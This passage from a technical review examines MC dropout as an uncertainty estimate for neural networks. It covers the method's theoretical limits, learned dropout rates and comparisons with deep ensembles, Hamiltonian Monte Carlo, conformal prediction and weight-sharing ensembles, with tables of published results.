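Osband, Aslanides and Cassirer (2018), in *Randomized Prior Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, proved a related result for any architecture: if the dropout rate and the penalty on the weights stay fixed, training on many copies of a dataset gives the same dropout distribution as training on one copy. They call the lemma somewhat contrived, since real data rarely consist of copies, but they found that the spread of a small ReLU network's predictions did not shrink as they added data.

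Verdoja and Kyrki (2020), in *Notes on the Behavior of MC Dropout*, worked out the case of K equal weights whose sum estimates the quantity. With keep probability p, an average measurement of ȳ and no penalty on the weights, the dropout distribution of the sum has

mean = Kpȳ / (Kp − p + 1)

variance = Kp(1 − p)ȳ² / (Kp − p + 1)²

Neither formula contains the number of measurements or their noise. The variance is also proportional to ȳ², so larger predictions get wider error bars whether or not they are less certain.

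Verdoja and Kyrki checked the formulas with 500 weights and 3,200 measurements averaging 10. At a dropout rate of 0.2, the predicted variance was 0.050. The measured variance was 0.058 with a noise standard deviation of 1, and 0.076 with a noise standard deviation of 10. They attribute the differences to sampling noise, but their million passes would leave an error of only about 0.1 per cent. Training probably left the weights slightly unequal, which raises the variance. With a weak prior, the true posterior standard deviation would be 0.018 for the less noisy data and 0.18 for the noisier data. The dropout formula gives 0.22 for both, which is about 13 times too wide for the less noisy data and nearly right for the noisier data.

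The spread can also vanish for the wrong reason. When Verdoja and Kyrki trained a deeper network on noisy measurements of a constant, the network learned to set all its weights to zero and store the constant in the last layer's bias. Dropout doesn't affect that bias, so every pass gave the same output.

A spread that never narrows leads to bad decisions. Suppose an agent repeatedly chooses between two slot machines that pay out 50 and 60 per cent of the time, and estimates each payout rate with one weight and a dropout rate of 0.2. It uses Thompson sampling, drawing a mask and playing the machine with the higher estimate. Even after it has learned both payout rates, it picks the worse machine 18 per cent of the time: 16 per cent because the mask drops only the better machine's weight, and 2 per cent because the mask drops both and the agent breaks the tie at random. Over a million plays,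 it loses about 18,000 payouts this way. Osband and colleagues proved that the loss in such a problem always grows in proportion to the number of plays, whereas with better approximations to the posterior it grows only logarithmically. Dropout can still help early on, when exploration is useful, as it did for Gal and Ghahramani's simulated agent.

### No extra uncertainty between two clusters

Uncertainty should also rise in a gap between two groups of training examples. Foong, Burt and colleagues (2020), in *On the Expressiveness of Approximate Inference in Bayesian Neural Networks*, proved that MC dropout cannot represent this in a ReLU network with one hidden layer. With dropout on the hidden units, the output for an input x is

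f(x) = c + Σ_k z_k v_k max(0, w_k x + b_k)

where each z_k is 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise. The z_k are independent, so the variances of the terms add:

Var[f(x)] = p(1 − p) Σ_k v_k² max(0, w_k x + b_k)²

Each squared term is zero on one side of a point and curves upwards on the other. The sum is therefore convex, so between any two points its graph never rises above the straight line joining them. If the variance is low at x = −1 and x = 1, it must be low everywhere between them.

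The true posterior has no such restriction. Consider the function

a · [max(0, x + 0.5) − 2 max(0, x) + max(0, x − 0.5)]

The combined output of the three units is a triangle between −0.5 and 0.5, with height 0.5a, and it is zero elsewhere, so data at −1 and 1 carry no information about a. If a has a standard deviation of 1, the prediction has a standard deviation of 0.5 at x = 0 and zero at both clusters. The units produce this pattern because their outgoing weights vary together, in the ratio 1 to −2 to 1.

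Dropout removes the units independently. With a = 1 and a dropout rate of 0.2, the standard deviation is 0.2 in the gap at x = 0 and 1.02 at the cluster at x = 1, so the network is about five times as uncertain at the cluster as in the gap.

This limitation applies to networks with one hidden layer. Foong and colleagues also proved that deeper networks can represent extra uncertainty in a gap, even with dropout. The proof shows that suitable weights exist, but in their experiments variational training of deeper networks could still fail in similar ways.

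### Where the dropout distribution puts its probability

Le Folgoc, Baltatzis and colleagues (2021), in *Is MC Dropout Bayesian?*, object that dropout considers only a finite set of weight settings. They tested this on a regression with ten bell-shaped functions, each multiplied by an unknown weight, for which the true posterior has an exact formula. Dropout produces 2^10 = 1,024 possible functions, and none of them was the true one. The KL divergence from the true posterior to the approximation was infinite for dropout, 3.2 for an independent Gaussian on each weight, and 0.8 for a Gaussian that could represent all the correlations between weights.

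The infinite divergence does not by itself show that dropout predicts badly, because 1,000 exact draws from the posterior would also have one and would give excellent predictions. Where dropout puts its points is a more serious problem. Training chooses one setting of the weights, and every other point is a copy of it with some weights set to zero. If a posterior over two weights has peaks at (3, 1) and (1, 3), dropout can put a point on the first peak, but its other points will then be at (3, 0), (0, 1) and (0, 0).

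The dropout distribution also depends on architectural details that should not matter. Suppose we replace the single weight in the first example with K weights that add up to the estimate, and shrink their priors so that the sum has the same prior as before. The true posterior for the sum is then the same for every K. But with plenty of data and a dropout rate of 0.2, the sum's standard deviation under dropout is 50 per cent of its mean for one weight, 5 per cent for 100 weights and 0.5 per cent for 10,000.

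Researchers disagree about whether dropout's approximate posterior has one peak or many. Gal and Ghahramani describe it as highly multimodal, because each group of weights is either near zero or near its trained value. This seems an advantage over a single Gaussian, since the true posterior has many peaks. Le Folgoc and colleagues reply that dropout's peaks are an artefact, because the method produces them even when the true posterior has only one. *Quantifying Model Uncertainty of Neural Network-based Turbulence Closures* (2024) argues that the approximate posterior probably has a single peak, because all the masks share the same trained weights.

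These positions are compatible if "mode" means two things. The distribution has many separate points in the space of weights, but the functions at those points are all variations on one trained network. Networks trained separately can reach quite different solutions.

### Letting the data set the dropout rate

The simplest reply to Osband's objection is to lower the dropout rate as data accumulate. Searching for the right rates by hand is impractical for large networks, because testing every combination of five rates across ten layers would take almost ten million training runs. In *Concrete Dropout*, Gal, Hron and Kendall (2017) adjust the rates by gradient descent during training, along with the weights.

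They used the same variational loss as before, but restored a term that is constant when the rate is fixed. For a layer whose masks cover K units, with dropout rate r, the KL term is approximately

(l²(1 − r)/2) ‖M‖² − K · H(r)

H(r) = −r log r − (1 − r) log(1 − r)

The entropy H(r) is highest at r = 0.5, so the entropy term pushes the rate towards 0.5, more strongly in wider layers. The data-fitting term usually pushes the rate down, because random masks make predictions worse. This second term grows with the number of examples, so with enough examples it outweighs the entropy term.

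One obstacle remained. A mask entry jumps between 0 and 1, so gradient descent can't tell how a small change in the rate would affect the loss. Concrete dropout replaces the jump with a steep but smooth curve. It draws a random number u between 0 and 1 and computes

z = sigmoid( [log r − log(1 − r) + log u − log(1 − u)] / 0.1 )

where sigmoid(a) = 1 / (1 + e^(−a)), and then multiplies the unit's output by 1 − z. With r = 0.2, a draw of u = 0.5 gives z ≈ 0.000001, which keeps the unit, and u = 0.9 gives z ≈ 0.9997, which drops it. Only draws near 0.8 give values in between.

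Learning the rate does not guarantee a correct spread. For the one-weight model, the loss has an exact minimum:

| Measurements (N) | Learned dropout rate | Dropout standard deviation | True standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.27 | 0.44 | 0.71 |
| 3 | 0.011 | 0.16 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 0.00000001 | 0.0002 | 0.30 |

The spread now shrinks, but much too fast, so a model that was too uncertain becomes far too confident. This happens because removing the model's only weight ruins the prediction, and after a few measurements the resulting error is too large to accept.

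Wide networks behave differently because they can lose units with little harm. Gal and colleagues trained networks with three hidden layers of 1,024 units on points from a noisy straight line. The learned dropout rates were near 0.5 with 10 points and between 0.2 and 0.4 with 10,000, and epistemic uncertainty fell as the data increased. On handwritten digits, the rates in the first two layers went to zero once there were enough examples, and accuracy was 98.6 per cent, the same as with hand-tuned rates.

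The gain in accuracy on a larger network was small. On the CamVid street scenes, a DenseNet scored a mean intersection over union of 65.8 without dropout. With a fixed dropout rate of 0.2, it scored 67.1 using weight averaging and 67.2 using sampling. With learned rates, it scored 67.2 using weight averaging and 67.4 using sampling. Learned rates also improved calibration. The main benefit was shorter training, since Gal and colleagues estimate that avoiding the search can save weeks.

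Practitioners still tune the hyperparameters of small networks by hand. When Barton and colleagues tuned theirs for astronomical spectra, accuracy clearly peaked at dropout rates between 8 and 18 per cent, while weight decay had only a slight effect. They chose a dropout rate of 12.5 per cent.

Accuracy is a loose guide to the right amount of uncertainty, though. In Verdoja and Kyrki's formula for a wide layer, the spread relative to the mean is proportional to √(r/(1 − r)), so it is 59 per cent larger at a dropout rate r of 18 per cent than at 8 per cent. The sampling error in a standard deviation from 50 passes is about 10 per cent. If the classifier behaves at all like that layer, the choice of rate within the best range affects its error bars far more than running more than 50 passes. Log-likelihood on held-out data would be a better test of the rates, because it penalises error bars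 that are too narrow or too wide.

### Treating the noise as part of the model

Another reply drops the claim that the masks approximate a posterior. *Dropout as a Structured Shrinkage Prior* (2018) treats the dropout noise as part of the prior. The rate is then chosen before seeing the data, and there is no reason for it to fall as data accumulate. *Pushing the bounds of dropout* (2018) also traces Osband's result to the fixed rate. It proposes a model in which the trained weights have a prior and the random masks are part of how the model produces its output.

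Le Folgoc and colleagues suggest a similar interpretation, in which the model has a prior that favours weights of zero. Dropout then makes a single best guess for the trained weights and draws masks from the prior without updating them on the data. They therefore reach a harsher conclusion, that the method is essentially non-Bayesian.

The disagreement is partly about names, but it affects how to interpret the output. If the masks belong to the model, averaging over them is the right way to make a prediction, and more passes bring the average closer to that model's exact prediction. But the spread across masks then no longer estimates how much the model could learn from more data, so it is a poor basis for deciding which data to collect.

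A user can also ignore the Bayesian question and treat the masked networks as an ensemble that takes little compute to train. What matters then is whether averaging them improves scores on held-out data and whether their disagreement identifies likely errors. Roy and colleagues' correlations between disagreement and the quality of brain outlines are evidence of this kind that doesn't depend on the theory. But this evidence covers only data like the test data, whereas a good approximation to the posterior would give some reason to trust the uncertainty on other data.

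### Comparison with long Markov chain runs

The most direct way to measure approximation error is to compute the true posterior almost exactly and compare the approximation with it. Izmailov and colleagues did this in 2021 with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, a kind of MCMC that simulates a particle sliding over a surface whose shape depends on the posterior. They used the whole training set for every step because random subsets introduce errors. A single sample could take tens of thousands of passes through the data. They used 60 million passes in total, enough to train an ordinary network 300,000 times at 200 passes each.

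To check the result, they compared variation between chains with variation within each chain. The chains agreed closely for about 91 per cent of the predicted probabilities on small photographs (CIFAR-10) and 98 per cent on film reviews, but some individual weights differed greatly between chains. The reference is therefore more reliable for predictions than for weights, and this comparison concerns predictions.

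The less compute-intensive methods tested gave predictive distributions distinct from the reference. Deep ensembles came about as close to it as a standard MCMC method that uses small batches of data, and closer than standard variational inference. This fits poorly with the usual theory, because many researchers regarded ensembles as the non-Bayesian alternative. The headline comparisons don't include MC dropout. It is a form of variational inference but uses a different family of distributions, so the result is only indirect evidence about it.

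They also found that a better approximation to the posterior does not always give better predictions. The reference beat ordinary training and deep ensembles on test data similar to the training data, but did surprisingly badly on test data from a different distribution. Predictions can therefore be poor even when the approximation error is small, if the model or prior is poor.

Such references need much less computation with the current MCMC methods that Sommer and Rügamer describe, so researchers could now check MC dropout directly on networks with millions of parameters.

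*Quantifying Out-of-Training Uncertainty of Neural-Network based Turbulence Closures* (Grogan, Dhulipala and colleagues, 2025) compares MC dropout with an exact Gaussian process, a deep ensemble and variational inference. The methods were trained to reproduce a known formula used in simulations of turbulent fluids, so every error could be measured exactly. Within the range of the training data, the Gaussian process had a root-mean-square error of 0.00002 and the deep ensemble had 0.0005. MC dropout was the least accurate of the four methods. The Gaussian process is a different model from the neural networks, so the gap between it and MC dropout combines approximation error with differences between the models.

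The dropout rate in this test was only 0.1 per cent. The network had three layers of 20 units before its output, so about 94 per cent of masks dropped nothing, and there was a 5 per cent chance that 50 passes would all be identical. The result is weak evidence about dropout in larger networks. The ranking of the methods is also unstable. In the same group's 2024 study, MC dropout had an error of 0.0012, well below the 0.0034 of variational inference.

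### When further passes stop helping

A layer of ten equal weights is small enough that the two errors can be calculated separately and exactly. Suppose 1,000 measurements average 2, with a noise variance of 1 and a weak prior. The true posterior has a mean of 2.00 and a standard deviation of 0.03. At a dropout rate of 0.2, Verdoja and Kyrki's formulas give a mean of 1.95 and a standard deviation of 0.31.

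The table breaks down the expected squared error of the predicted mean, in thousandths. Its last column gives the typical sampling error in the estimated standard deviation.

| Passes (T) | Sampling error of the mean, squared | Approximation error of the mean, squared | Total | Sampling error of the standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95.2 | 2.4 | 97.6 | – |
| 10 | 9.5 | 2.4 | 11.9 | 0.07 |
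| 40 | 2.4 | 2.4 | 4.8 | 0.03 |
| 50 | 1.9 | 2.4 | 4.3 | 0.03 |
| 200 | 0.5 | 2.4 | 2.9 | 0.02 |
| 1,000 | 0.1 | 2.4 | 2.5 | 0.01 |

At 40 passes, the sampling error in the mean is as large as the error that more passes cannot remove, which is 2.4. Going from 200 passes to 1,000 takes five times the compute and reduces the total error by only 13 per cent.

The accuracy of the uncertainty estimate levels off much sooner. The dropout standard deviation is too large by 0.28, while the sampling error is only 0.07 even with ten passes. Running 1,000 passes instead of ten makes the estimate more precise, but it remains about ten times too large.

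In this example the two errors in the mean are equal at 4K passes, where K is the number of weights in the layer, so a layer of 100 weights would benefit from up to about 400 passes. Its mean is almost exactly right, but its standard deviation is still 0.10 instead of 0.03.

Practitioners usually can't compute the true posterior, but they can test for this problem by training the same network on a quarter of the data. When data are plentiful, the true posterior's spread should roughly double. If the dropout spread hardly changes, the remedy is a different dropout rate or method, because extra passes would only give a more precise estimate of the wrong spread.

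## What does the extra compute buy compared with a single network or a deep ensemble?

Compared with one ordinary pass, fifty dropout passes usually raise accuracy by a fraction of a percentage point and improve calibration by more. They also help detect inputs unlike the training data. A deep ensemble of five networks usually does better on all three with a tenth of the prediction compute, but it needs several times the training compute and five times the memory. In several comparisons from 2025 and 2026, however, MC dropout gave better uncertainty estimates than an ensemble.

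### Accuracy

In 2017, Kendall and Gal compared 50 dropout passes with a method that needs only one. In this second method the network predicts a noise level for each pixel along with its answer, and training uses the noise level to discount large errors. For depth estimation, where the network predicts the distance to every point in a photograph, a pixel with error e contributes

e · exp(−s) + s

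to the loss, where s is the logarithm of the predicted noise variance. With s = 0, an error of 4 costs 4. With s = log 4 ≈ 1.39, the same error costs only 2.39, so a few badly measured pixels distort training less. The added s stops the network from predicting high noise everywhere.

The table gives results for two segmentation datasets and two depth datasets. CamVid contains street scenes, NYUv2 contains indoor scenes, and Make3D contains outdoor photographs with distances from a laser scanner. The segmentation score is the mean intersection over union (higher is better). The depth score is the average error as a fraction of the true distance (lower is better).

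| | CamVid segmentation | NYUv2 segmentation | Make3D depth | NYUv2 depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 67.1 | 36.5 | 0.167 | 0.117 |
| Predicted noise, one pass | 67.4 | 37.1 | 0.149 | 0.112 |
| 50 dropout passes | 67.2 | 36.7 | 0.162 | 0.114 |
| Both | 67.5 | 37.3 | 0.149 | 0.110 |

Fifty dropout passes improved all of these scores, but modelling the noise improved each of them more. The gains from dropout in segmentation, 0.1 and 0.2 points, could be due to chance, because Kendall and Gal don't report how much scores vary between training runs. The comparison also depends on the measure. On Make3D, dropout sampling had the lowest root-mean-square error, which gives large errors more weight, at 3.87, compared with 3.92 for the baseline, 3.93 with predicted noise and 4.08 with both.

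These networks are long out of date, but averaging still improves accuracy modestly. In the turbulence study by Grogan and colleagues, one network had an error of 0.00059 and an ensemble of 40 had an error of 0.00046, 22 per cent lower for 40 times the compute.

### Warning on unfamiliar inputs

Kendall and Gal found dropout sampling more useful on data unlike the training data. They trained the depth model on all, half or a quarter of Make3D, then measured its average uncertainty on Make3D test images and on indoor scenes from NYUv2.

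| Training data | Test data | Predicted noise variance | Epistemic variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quarter of Make3D | Make3D | 0.506 | 7.73 |
| Half of Make3D | Make3D | 0.521 | 4.38 |
| All of Make3D | Make3D | 0.485 | 2.78 |
| Quarter of Make3D | NYUv2 | 0.388 | 15.0 |
| All of Make3D | NYUv2 | 0.461 | 4.87 |

For the model trained on all of Make3D, the epistemic variance rose from 2.78 to 4.87 on the indoor scenes, while the predicted noise fell slightly. A system relying only on predicted noise would have had no sign that the images were unfamiliar.

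The epistemic variance also fell as the training data grew, although the dropout rate stayed at 0.2. Quadrupling the data cut the standard deviation by a factor of 1.7, fairly close to the factor of 2 expected from a true posterior with plentiful data. The spread can therefore narrow with more data in deep networks, unlike in the one-weight models where it never narrows.

As Gal warned in his thesis, though, absolute variances are not comparable between networks. The fully trained model's variance on unfamiliar scenes (4.87) is lower than the quarter-data model's on familiar ones (7.73). Dataset averages also don't show how many individual images an alarm would catch.

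In segmentation, the epistemic variance rose almost ninefold when the CamVid model received indoor scenes. The entropy measuring predicted noise also more than doubled, from 0.111 to 0.264, so one pass would have given some warning too. One pass is also enough to find likely errors on familiar images. Kendall and Gal discarded the most uncertain pixels first and tracked how often the remaining predictions were right. The curves for predicted noise and dropout sampling were very similar.

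Sampling can also fail to signal that an input is far from the training data. Grefsrud and colleagues drew almost all of their training points within about 30 units of the origin, then tested ReLU networks at distances of 80 to 120 and 700 to 1,000. The spread of the class probabilities was approximately zero at both ranges, for MC dropout and for an ensemble. This is probably because ReLU networks become overconfident far from their training data, and here all the sampled networks favoured the same class. A Gaussian process gave clearly higher uncertainty in the same places.

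### What each method costs

The table shows resource use as a multiple of what one ordinary network needs. T is the number of dropout passes, K is the number of networks in an ensemble, and f is the fraction of the computation that comes before the first dropout layer.

| | Training compute | Stored weights | Prediction compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| One network | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| MC dropout throughout | 1 to 1.5 | 1 | T |
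| MC dropout in the last layers | about 1 | 1 | 1 + (T − 1)(1 − f) |
| Deep ensemble | K | K | K |

Dropout slows training, so networks that use it often train for longer. In *Evaluating Scalable Bayesian Deep Learning Methods for Robust Computer Vision*, Gustafsson, Danelljan and Schön (2019) trained a segmentation network with dropout for 60,000 steps and each member of an ensemble for 40,000. In *Pitfalls of In-Domain Uncertainty Estimation and Ensembling in Deep Learning*, Ashukha, Molchanov and colleagues (2020) trained one image classifier for 400 passes through the data with dropout and 300 without.

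A deep ensemble takes more compute to train than a dropout network, but it can use less in total because it needs fewer passes per prediction. For that classifier and a training set of 50,000 images, a training step on one image counts as three forward passes, since computing the gradients takes about twice as much work as the pass itself. Training five networks then takes the equivalent of 225 million passes, and training one dropout network takes 60 million. If the ensemble uses 5 passes per prediction and MC dropout uses 50, the ensemble has used less compute in total after about 3.7 million predictions. A busy online service reaches that number quickly, but a research project may never reach it.

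### Calibration when the data drift

In *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019) tested how well classifiers stay calibrated as the test data become less like the training data. They trained classifiers on photographs from CIFAR-10 (10 classes) and ImageNet (1,000 classes), then distorted the test images in 16 ways, such as blurring, at five levels of severity each.

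The comparison included a one-pass correction called temperature scaling. It divides all of a network's scores by one constant, the temperature, so the predicted class never changes. The temperature is chosen to give the best log-likelihood on held-out data. If a two-class network has scores of 4 and 0, its confidence is 98 per cent. With a temperature of 2, the scores become 2 and 0, and the confidence falls to 88 per cent.

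The table gives the median over all 80 distortions. The Brier score adds up the squared differences between the predicted probabilities and the true values, which are 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. Lower is better for both measures.

| | CIFAR-10: Brier score | CIFAR-10: calibration error | ImageNet: Brier score | ImageNet: calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One network | 0.425 | 0.127 | 0.733 | 0.102 |
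| One network, temperature scaling | 0.392 | 0.049 | 0.726 | 0.072 |
| Dropout before the last layer, 128 passes | 0.416 | 0.136 | 0.723 | 0.071 |
| Dropout throughout, 128 passes | 0.349 | 0.034 | 0.754 | 0.043 |
| Ensemble of 10 networks | 0.299 | 0.037 | 0.667 | 0.032 |

At the median distortion on CIFAR-10, MC dropout and the ensemble were about equally well calibrated, and temperature scaling came close to both with only one forward pass. The ensemble was better calibrated at more severe distortions, with a calibration error of 0.110 at the upper quartile, compared with 0.174 for MC dropout and 0.180 for temperature scaling. A temperature chosen on clean images evidently doesn't suit badly distorted ones.

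On ImageNet, MC dropout had a lower calibration error than the single network but a worse Brier score, which suggests that dropout made the predictions less accurate. Ovadia and colleagues tuned each method's settings on the other datasets but not on ImageNet, so a better dropout rate might have reduced accuracy less.

On CIFAR-10, applying dropout only before the last layer was hardly better than one ordinary pass, and its calibration error was slightly higher. Taking more samples made little difference. Restricting dropout to the end of a network avoids nearly all the extra compute of sampling, but it provided almost none of the benefit in this test.

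MC dropout had an advantage in this comparison because it used almost 13 times as many passes as the ensemble. But both methods gained little beyond about five samples, so the ranking would probably have been the same with equal budgets. Ovadia and colleagues also checked whether the ensemble did better only because it had more weights. They doubled the number of filters in the single network and in the dropout network, and neither became more accurate or better calibrated on moderately or severely distorted images.

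The ensemble also came first on text classification and on recognising unfamiliar bacterial DNA. An exception was click prediction on a dataset of 37 million online advertisements. Ovadia and colleagues simulated drift there by replacing categorical features with random values, and MC dropout had a better Brier score than the ensemble once they had replaced more than 60 per cent of these features. On handwritten digits, variational inference did best under drift, but it was hard to train on larger problems.

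### The same number of passes for both methods

Gustafsson and colleagues compared MC dropout with ensembles using the same number of passes for each. They trained the networks on computer-generated driving scenes and tested them on real ones, as a stand-in for the unfamiliar conditions a car might meet. One task was depth completion, which fills in the gaps between sparse laser measurements of distance, with 18,930 training images and 1,000 test images. The other was street-scene segmentation, with 2,975 training images and 500 test images. They trained 33 networks for the first task and 26 for the second, so that they could draw several different ensembles of each size and measure how much the results varied.

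They scored how well the uncertainty ranked pixels by error. To do this, they discarded pixels from the most to the least uncertain and compared the remaining error with what they would have got by discarding the pixels with the largest true errors first. They also scored calibration. For depth, they computed how often the true distance fell inside the predicted interval at 100 levels of confidence, and averaged the gap between that share and the stated level.

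Ensembles ranked the pixels better than MC dropout at every number of passes, although both methods improved with more. The methods differed more in calibration. In depth completion, the ensemble's calibration improved as networks were added, while MC dropout's steadily worsened with more passes. Extra passes widen the predicted intervals on average and make the central prediction more accurate, and both effects increase the share of true values that fall inside the intervals. Since calibration got worse, MC dropout's intervals were probably too wide to begin with.

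In segmentation, MC dropout improved with more passes but levelled off while still somewhat overconfident. The ensemble's calibration error fell sharply, then levelled off with slightly underconfident predictions, which is usually the safer error for driving.

Gustafsson and colleagues also measured approximation error directly on two small problems where they could run Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, the reference method in the 2021 study by Izmailov and colleagues. The networks had two hidden layers of 10 units. With 8 to 256 samples, the ensemble's predictions were closer to the reference than those of MC dropout, even with the best of several dropout rates they tried. Results from networks this small are weak evidence about large ones, but this comparison includes MC dropout, which the headline comparisons of the 2021 study left out.

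MC dropout has more settings to tune than an ensemble, including the dropout rate and where the dropout layers go. Gustafsson and colleagues acknowledge that careful tuning might close the gap with ensembles on some tasks. They placed dropout only in the middle of the depth network and after the last four blocks of the segmentation network's main part.

### How many networks is MC dropout worth?

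Ashukha and colleagues expressed the value of each sampling method as the size of the deep ensemble that performs equally well. They call this the deep ensemble equivalent, and they calculated it in three steps:

1. Choose the best temperature for each method on half of the test set and measure the log-likelihood on the other half, repeating this with five random splits.
2. Do the same for deep ensembles of every size.
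3. Find the ensemble size with the same score, interpolating between whole numbers.

Suppose one network scores −0.80 and an ensemble of two scores −0.74. If 50 dropout passes score −0.76, they achieve two thirds of that improvement, so by linear interpolation they are equivalent to an ensemble of 1.67 networks.

The calculation required Ashukha and colleagues to train 128 networks for each architecture on CIFAR-10 and on CIFAR-100, and 50 networks on ImageNet. They found that many popular methods must average dozens of samples to match an ensemble of a few networks. MC dropout was in the weakest group, along with variational inference and the Laplace approximation, which fits a bell curve around one trained network. They tested MC dropout on only two architectures. In one of these, VGG, they used dropout only in the last layers because more dropout made the results worse.

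On CIFAR-10, a single network with temperature scaling came close to MC dropout for WideResNet, which has dropout throughout, but not for VGG. Some of the reported benefit of sampling therefore came from comparing it with a single network without temperature scaling.

Extra passes can also be used for test-time augmentation, which runs one network on several randomly cropped or flipped copies of an image and averages the results. On ImageNet, this made a single network perform nearly as well as a deep ensemble with the same number of passes. When Ashukha and colleagues combined augmentation with MC dropout, it did only about as well as augmentation with an ordinary network. For classifying photographs with 20 passes, 20 crops may work better than 20 masks. However, augmentation doesn't sample different weights, and these tests used images similar to the training data.

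### Why separate training helps

The usual explanation is that all dropout masks are variations on one trained solution, while networks trained from different random starts reach different ones. A simple model shows why this matters. Suppose that each training run produces a network whose error at a given input has variance a, and that masks add a further variance s². If these errors are independent, the average of T masked passes through one network has an error variance of

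a + s²/T

and the average of K networks without dropout has an error variance of

a/K

If a and s² are both 1, fifty masks give 1.02 and five networks give 0.2. Adding masks cannot bring the result below 1, because every mask shares the error of the same training run. Neither method removes errors common to all training runs, such as those caused by misleading data.

*Reliable uncertainty quantification for 2D/3D anatomical landmark localization using multi-output conformal prediction* (2025) cites a 2020 paper by Fort and colleagues for the argument that ensembles usually perform better because their members are less correlated. Results from Ashukha and colleagues support this argument. They tested two methods that save several networks from one long training run, periodically raising the learning rate so that the weights move to a new solution each time. On the CIFAR datasets, the value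 of these methods grew almost in proportion to the number of saved networks, while the value of methods confined to one solution levelled off.

This explanation is incomplete, because two other methods in the same study also saved or sampled weights around a single solution and still clearly beat MC dropout. Part of MC dropout's weakness must therefore be that random masks poorly represent even the one solution they vary.

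### Recent results in favour of MC dropout

Deep ensembles still perform best in standard image tests. *Is BatchEnsemble a Single Model?* (2026) trained ResNet-18 classifiers on CIFAR-10 with five random seeds. The deep ensemble was the most accurate, the best calibrated and the best at separating familiar images from photographs of house numbers. MC dropout was better than a single network. On the most severely distorted images, however, even the ensemble had an accuracy of only 57.5 per cent and a calibration error of 0.21.

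Results outside photography are more mixed. *Uncertainty Quantification for AI-Driven Crash Simulation Surrogates* (2026) compared the methods on networks that predict the outcome of simulated crashes of a car's bumper beam. MC dropout used 50 passes, with dropout rates learned by concrete dropout, and the ensemble had ten members. The ensemble's predictions were more accurate, but its intervals contained less than half the required share of true values. The MC dropout intervals contained the required share, but they were somewhat too wide, which makes that share easier to reach.

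The ensemble took about 10 hours to train on an Nvidia A100, while the dropout network took 2.6 hours on a T4, a much slower GPU. According to the paper, training the dropout network takes a tenth of the compute needed for the ensemble. At prediction time, however, dropout uses five times as much compute as the ensemble because it runs 50 passes instead of 10.

MC dropout also did best at detecting unfamiliar brain signals in *The Challenge of Out-Of-Distribution Detection in Motor Imagery BCIs* (2026), a study of brain–computer interfaces that recognise imagined movements. Across all datasets, MC dropout's detection score was 0.057 higher than the deep ensemble's, with a standard error of 0.010, and 0.071 higher than the score from a single network's plain confidence. The ensemble's 0.014 advantage over the single network was not statistically significant.

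One reason for such results may be that separately trained networks sometimes end up agreeing. *Localising Dropout Variance in Twin Networks* (2025) studied networks that estimate a treatment's effect by predicting each person's outcome with and without it, and measured the rank correlation between the predicted variance and the true error. An ensemble of five did better than MC dropout when the test data had shifted strongly, because its members then disagreed. When the members gave similar answers, their disagreement carried little information, while MC dropout's correlation stayed between about 0.21 and 0.45 in all the test conditions. Dropout has the defect that its predictions keep varying even when more training data should have removed the variation, but here that made it the steadier method.

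### One network with corrected intervals

If a user needs intervals that contain the truth 90 per cent of the time, correcting them after training may matter more than the choice between dropout and an ensemble. Yu, Ho and Wang (2025), in *A Conformal Prediction Framework for Uncertainty Quantification in Physics-Informed Neural Networks*, did this for networks that solve differential equations, using a method called conformal prediction. A common version starts from any rough estimate of uncertainty, σ, and works as follows:

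1. On held-out examples, divide each actual error by σ for that example.
2. Find the number q that 90 per cent of these ratios don't exceed.
3. For a new input, predict the network's output plus or minus qσ.

If q is 2.4, the rough estimates were too small for 90 per cent intervals, and multiplying them by 2.4 corrects them. The method guarantees that the intervals contain the true value 90 per cent of the time, averaged over inputs, whatever the network or the shape of the errors. The exact version raises q slightly to allow for the limited number of held-out examples. The guarantee requires new inputs to come from the same source as the held-out ones, so it no longer holds when the data drift.

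The rough estimate can come from MC dropout, but Yu and colleagues also used the distance from the new input to the nearest training points, which needs no extra passes through the network. Since q multiplies every interval equally, it doesn't show which inputs are hard. After this correction, the remaining reason to sample is to rank the inputs better, which gives narrower intervals on easy inputs and wider ones on hard inputs. Yu and colleagues also describe a local version in which the correction varies between regions.

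### Ensembles that share weights

Several methods try to get the benefit of an ensemble without training and storing K complete networks.

BatchEnsemble keeps one weight matrix W per layer and gives each member two short lists of numbers, r and s. The member multiplies the layer's inputs by r and its outputs by s, which effectively gives it its own weight matrix. *Evaluating Prediction Uncertainty Estimates from BatchEnsemble* (2026) explains that a layer with p inputs and q outputs needs only p + q extra numbers per member, compared with pq for a separate network. With 512 inputs and 512 outputs, that is 1,024 numbers instead of 262,144, so ten members add about 4 per cent to the storage. Prediction still takes almost as much arithmetic as with separate networks, since every member needs its own pass.

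Other methods also reduce the arithmetic. Packed-Ensembles divides one network into several narrower ones that run side by side. MIMO (multi-input multi-output) trains one network to process several inputs at once, then gives it copies of the same input at prediction time.

*Torch-Uncertainty* (2025), a software library for uncertainty estimation, includes benchmarks of all of these. The table gives each one's compute per prediction relative to a single network, and its expected calibration error on one of the benchmarks.

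| Method | Prediction compute | Calibration error (per cent) |
|---|---|---|
| One network | 1 | 20.8 |
| MC dropout | 10 | 20.4 |
| BatchEnsemble | 4 | 18.7 |
| MIMO | 1.02 | 17.4 |
| Packed-Ensembles | 1.01 | 23.6 |
| Deep ensemble | 4 | 14.6 |

The deep ensemble was the best calibrated and used less than half the compute of MC dropout, which barely improved on the single network. MIMO gave about half of the ensemble's improvement with almost no extra compute. Packed-Ensembles was worse calibrated than the single network here, and the ranking of the methods varied between benchmarks.

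Shared weights may leave the members too similar. In *Is BatchEnsemble a Single Model?*, BatchEnsemble's members almost never disagreed, even on distorted and unfamiliar images, and its calibration was only marginally better than a single network's. The starting values of r and s may affect how similar the members are. The software library *probly* (2026) draws them around 1 with a standard deviation of 0.5 on CIFAR-10 but only 0.1 on ImageNet, so its ImageNet members start out nearly identical.

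The library also includes an ensemble whose members share every layer except the last, much like the network with ten heads that Klein timed. Another way to share weights is to use a fixed set of dropout masks, which *VOLTA* (2026) describes as a middle ground between MC dropout and deep ensembles.

### Which tasks justify the cost

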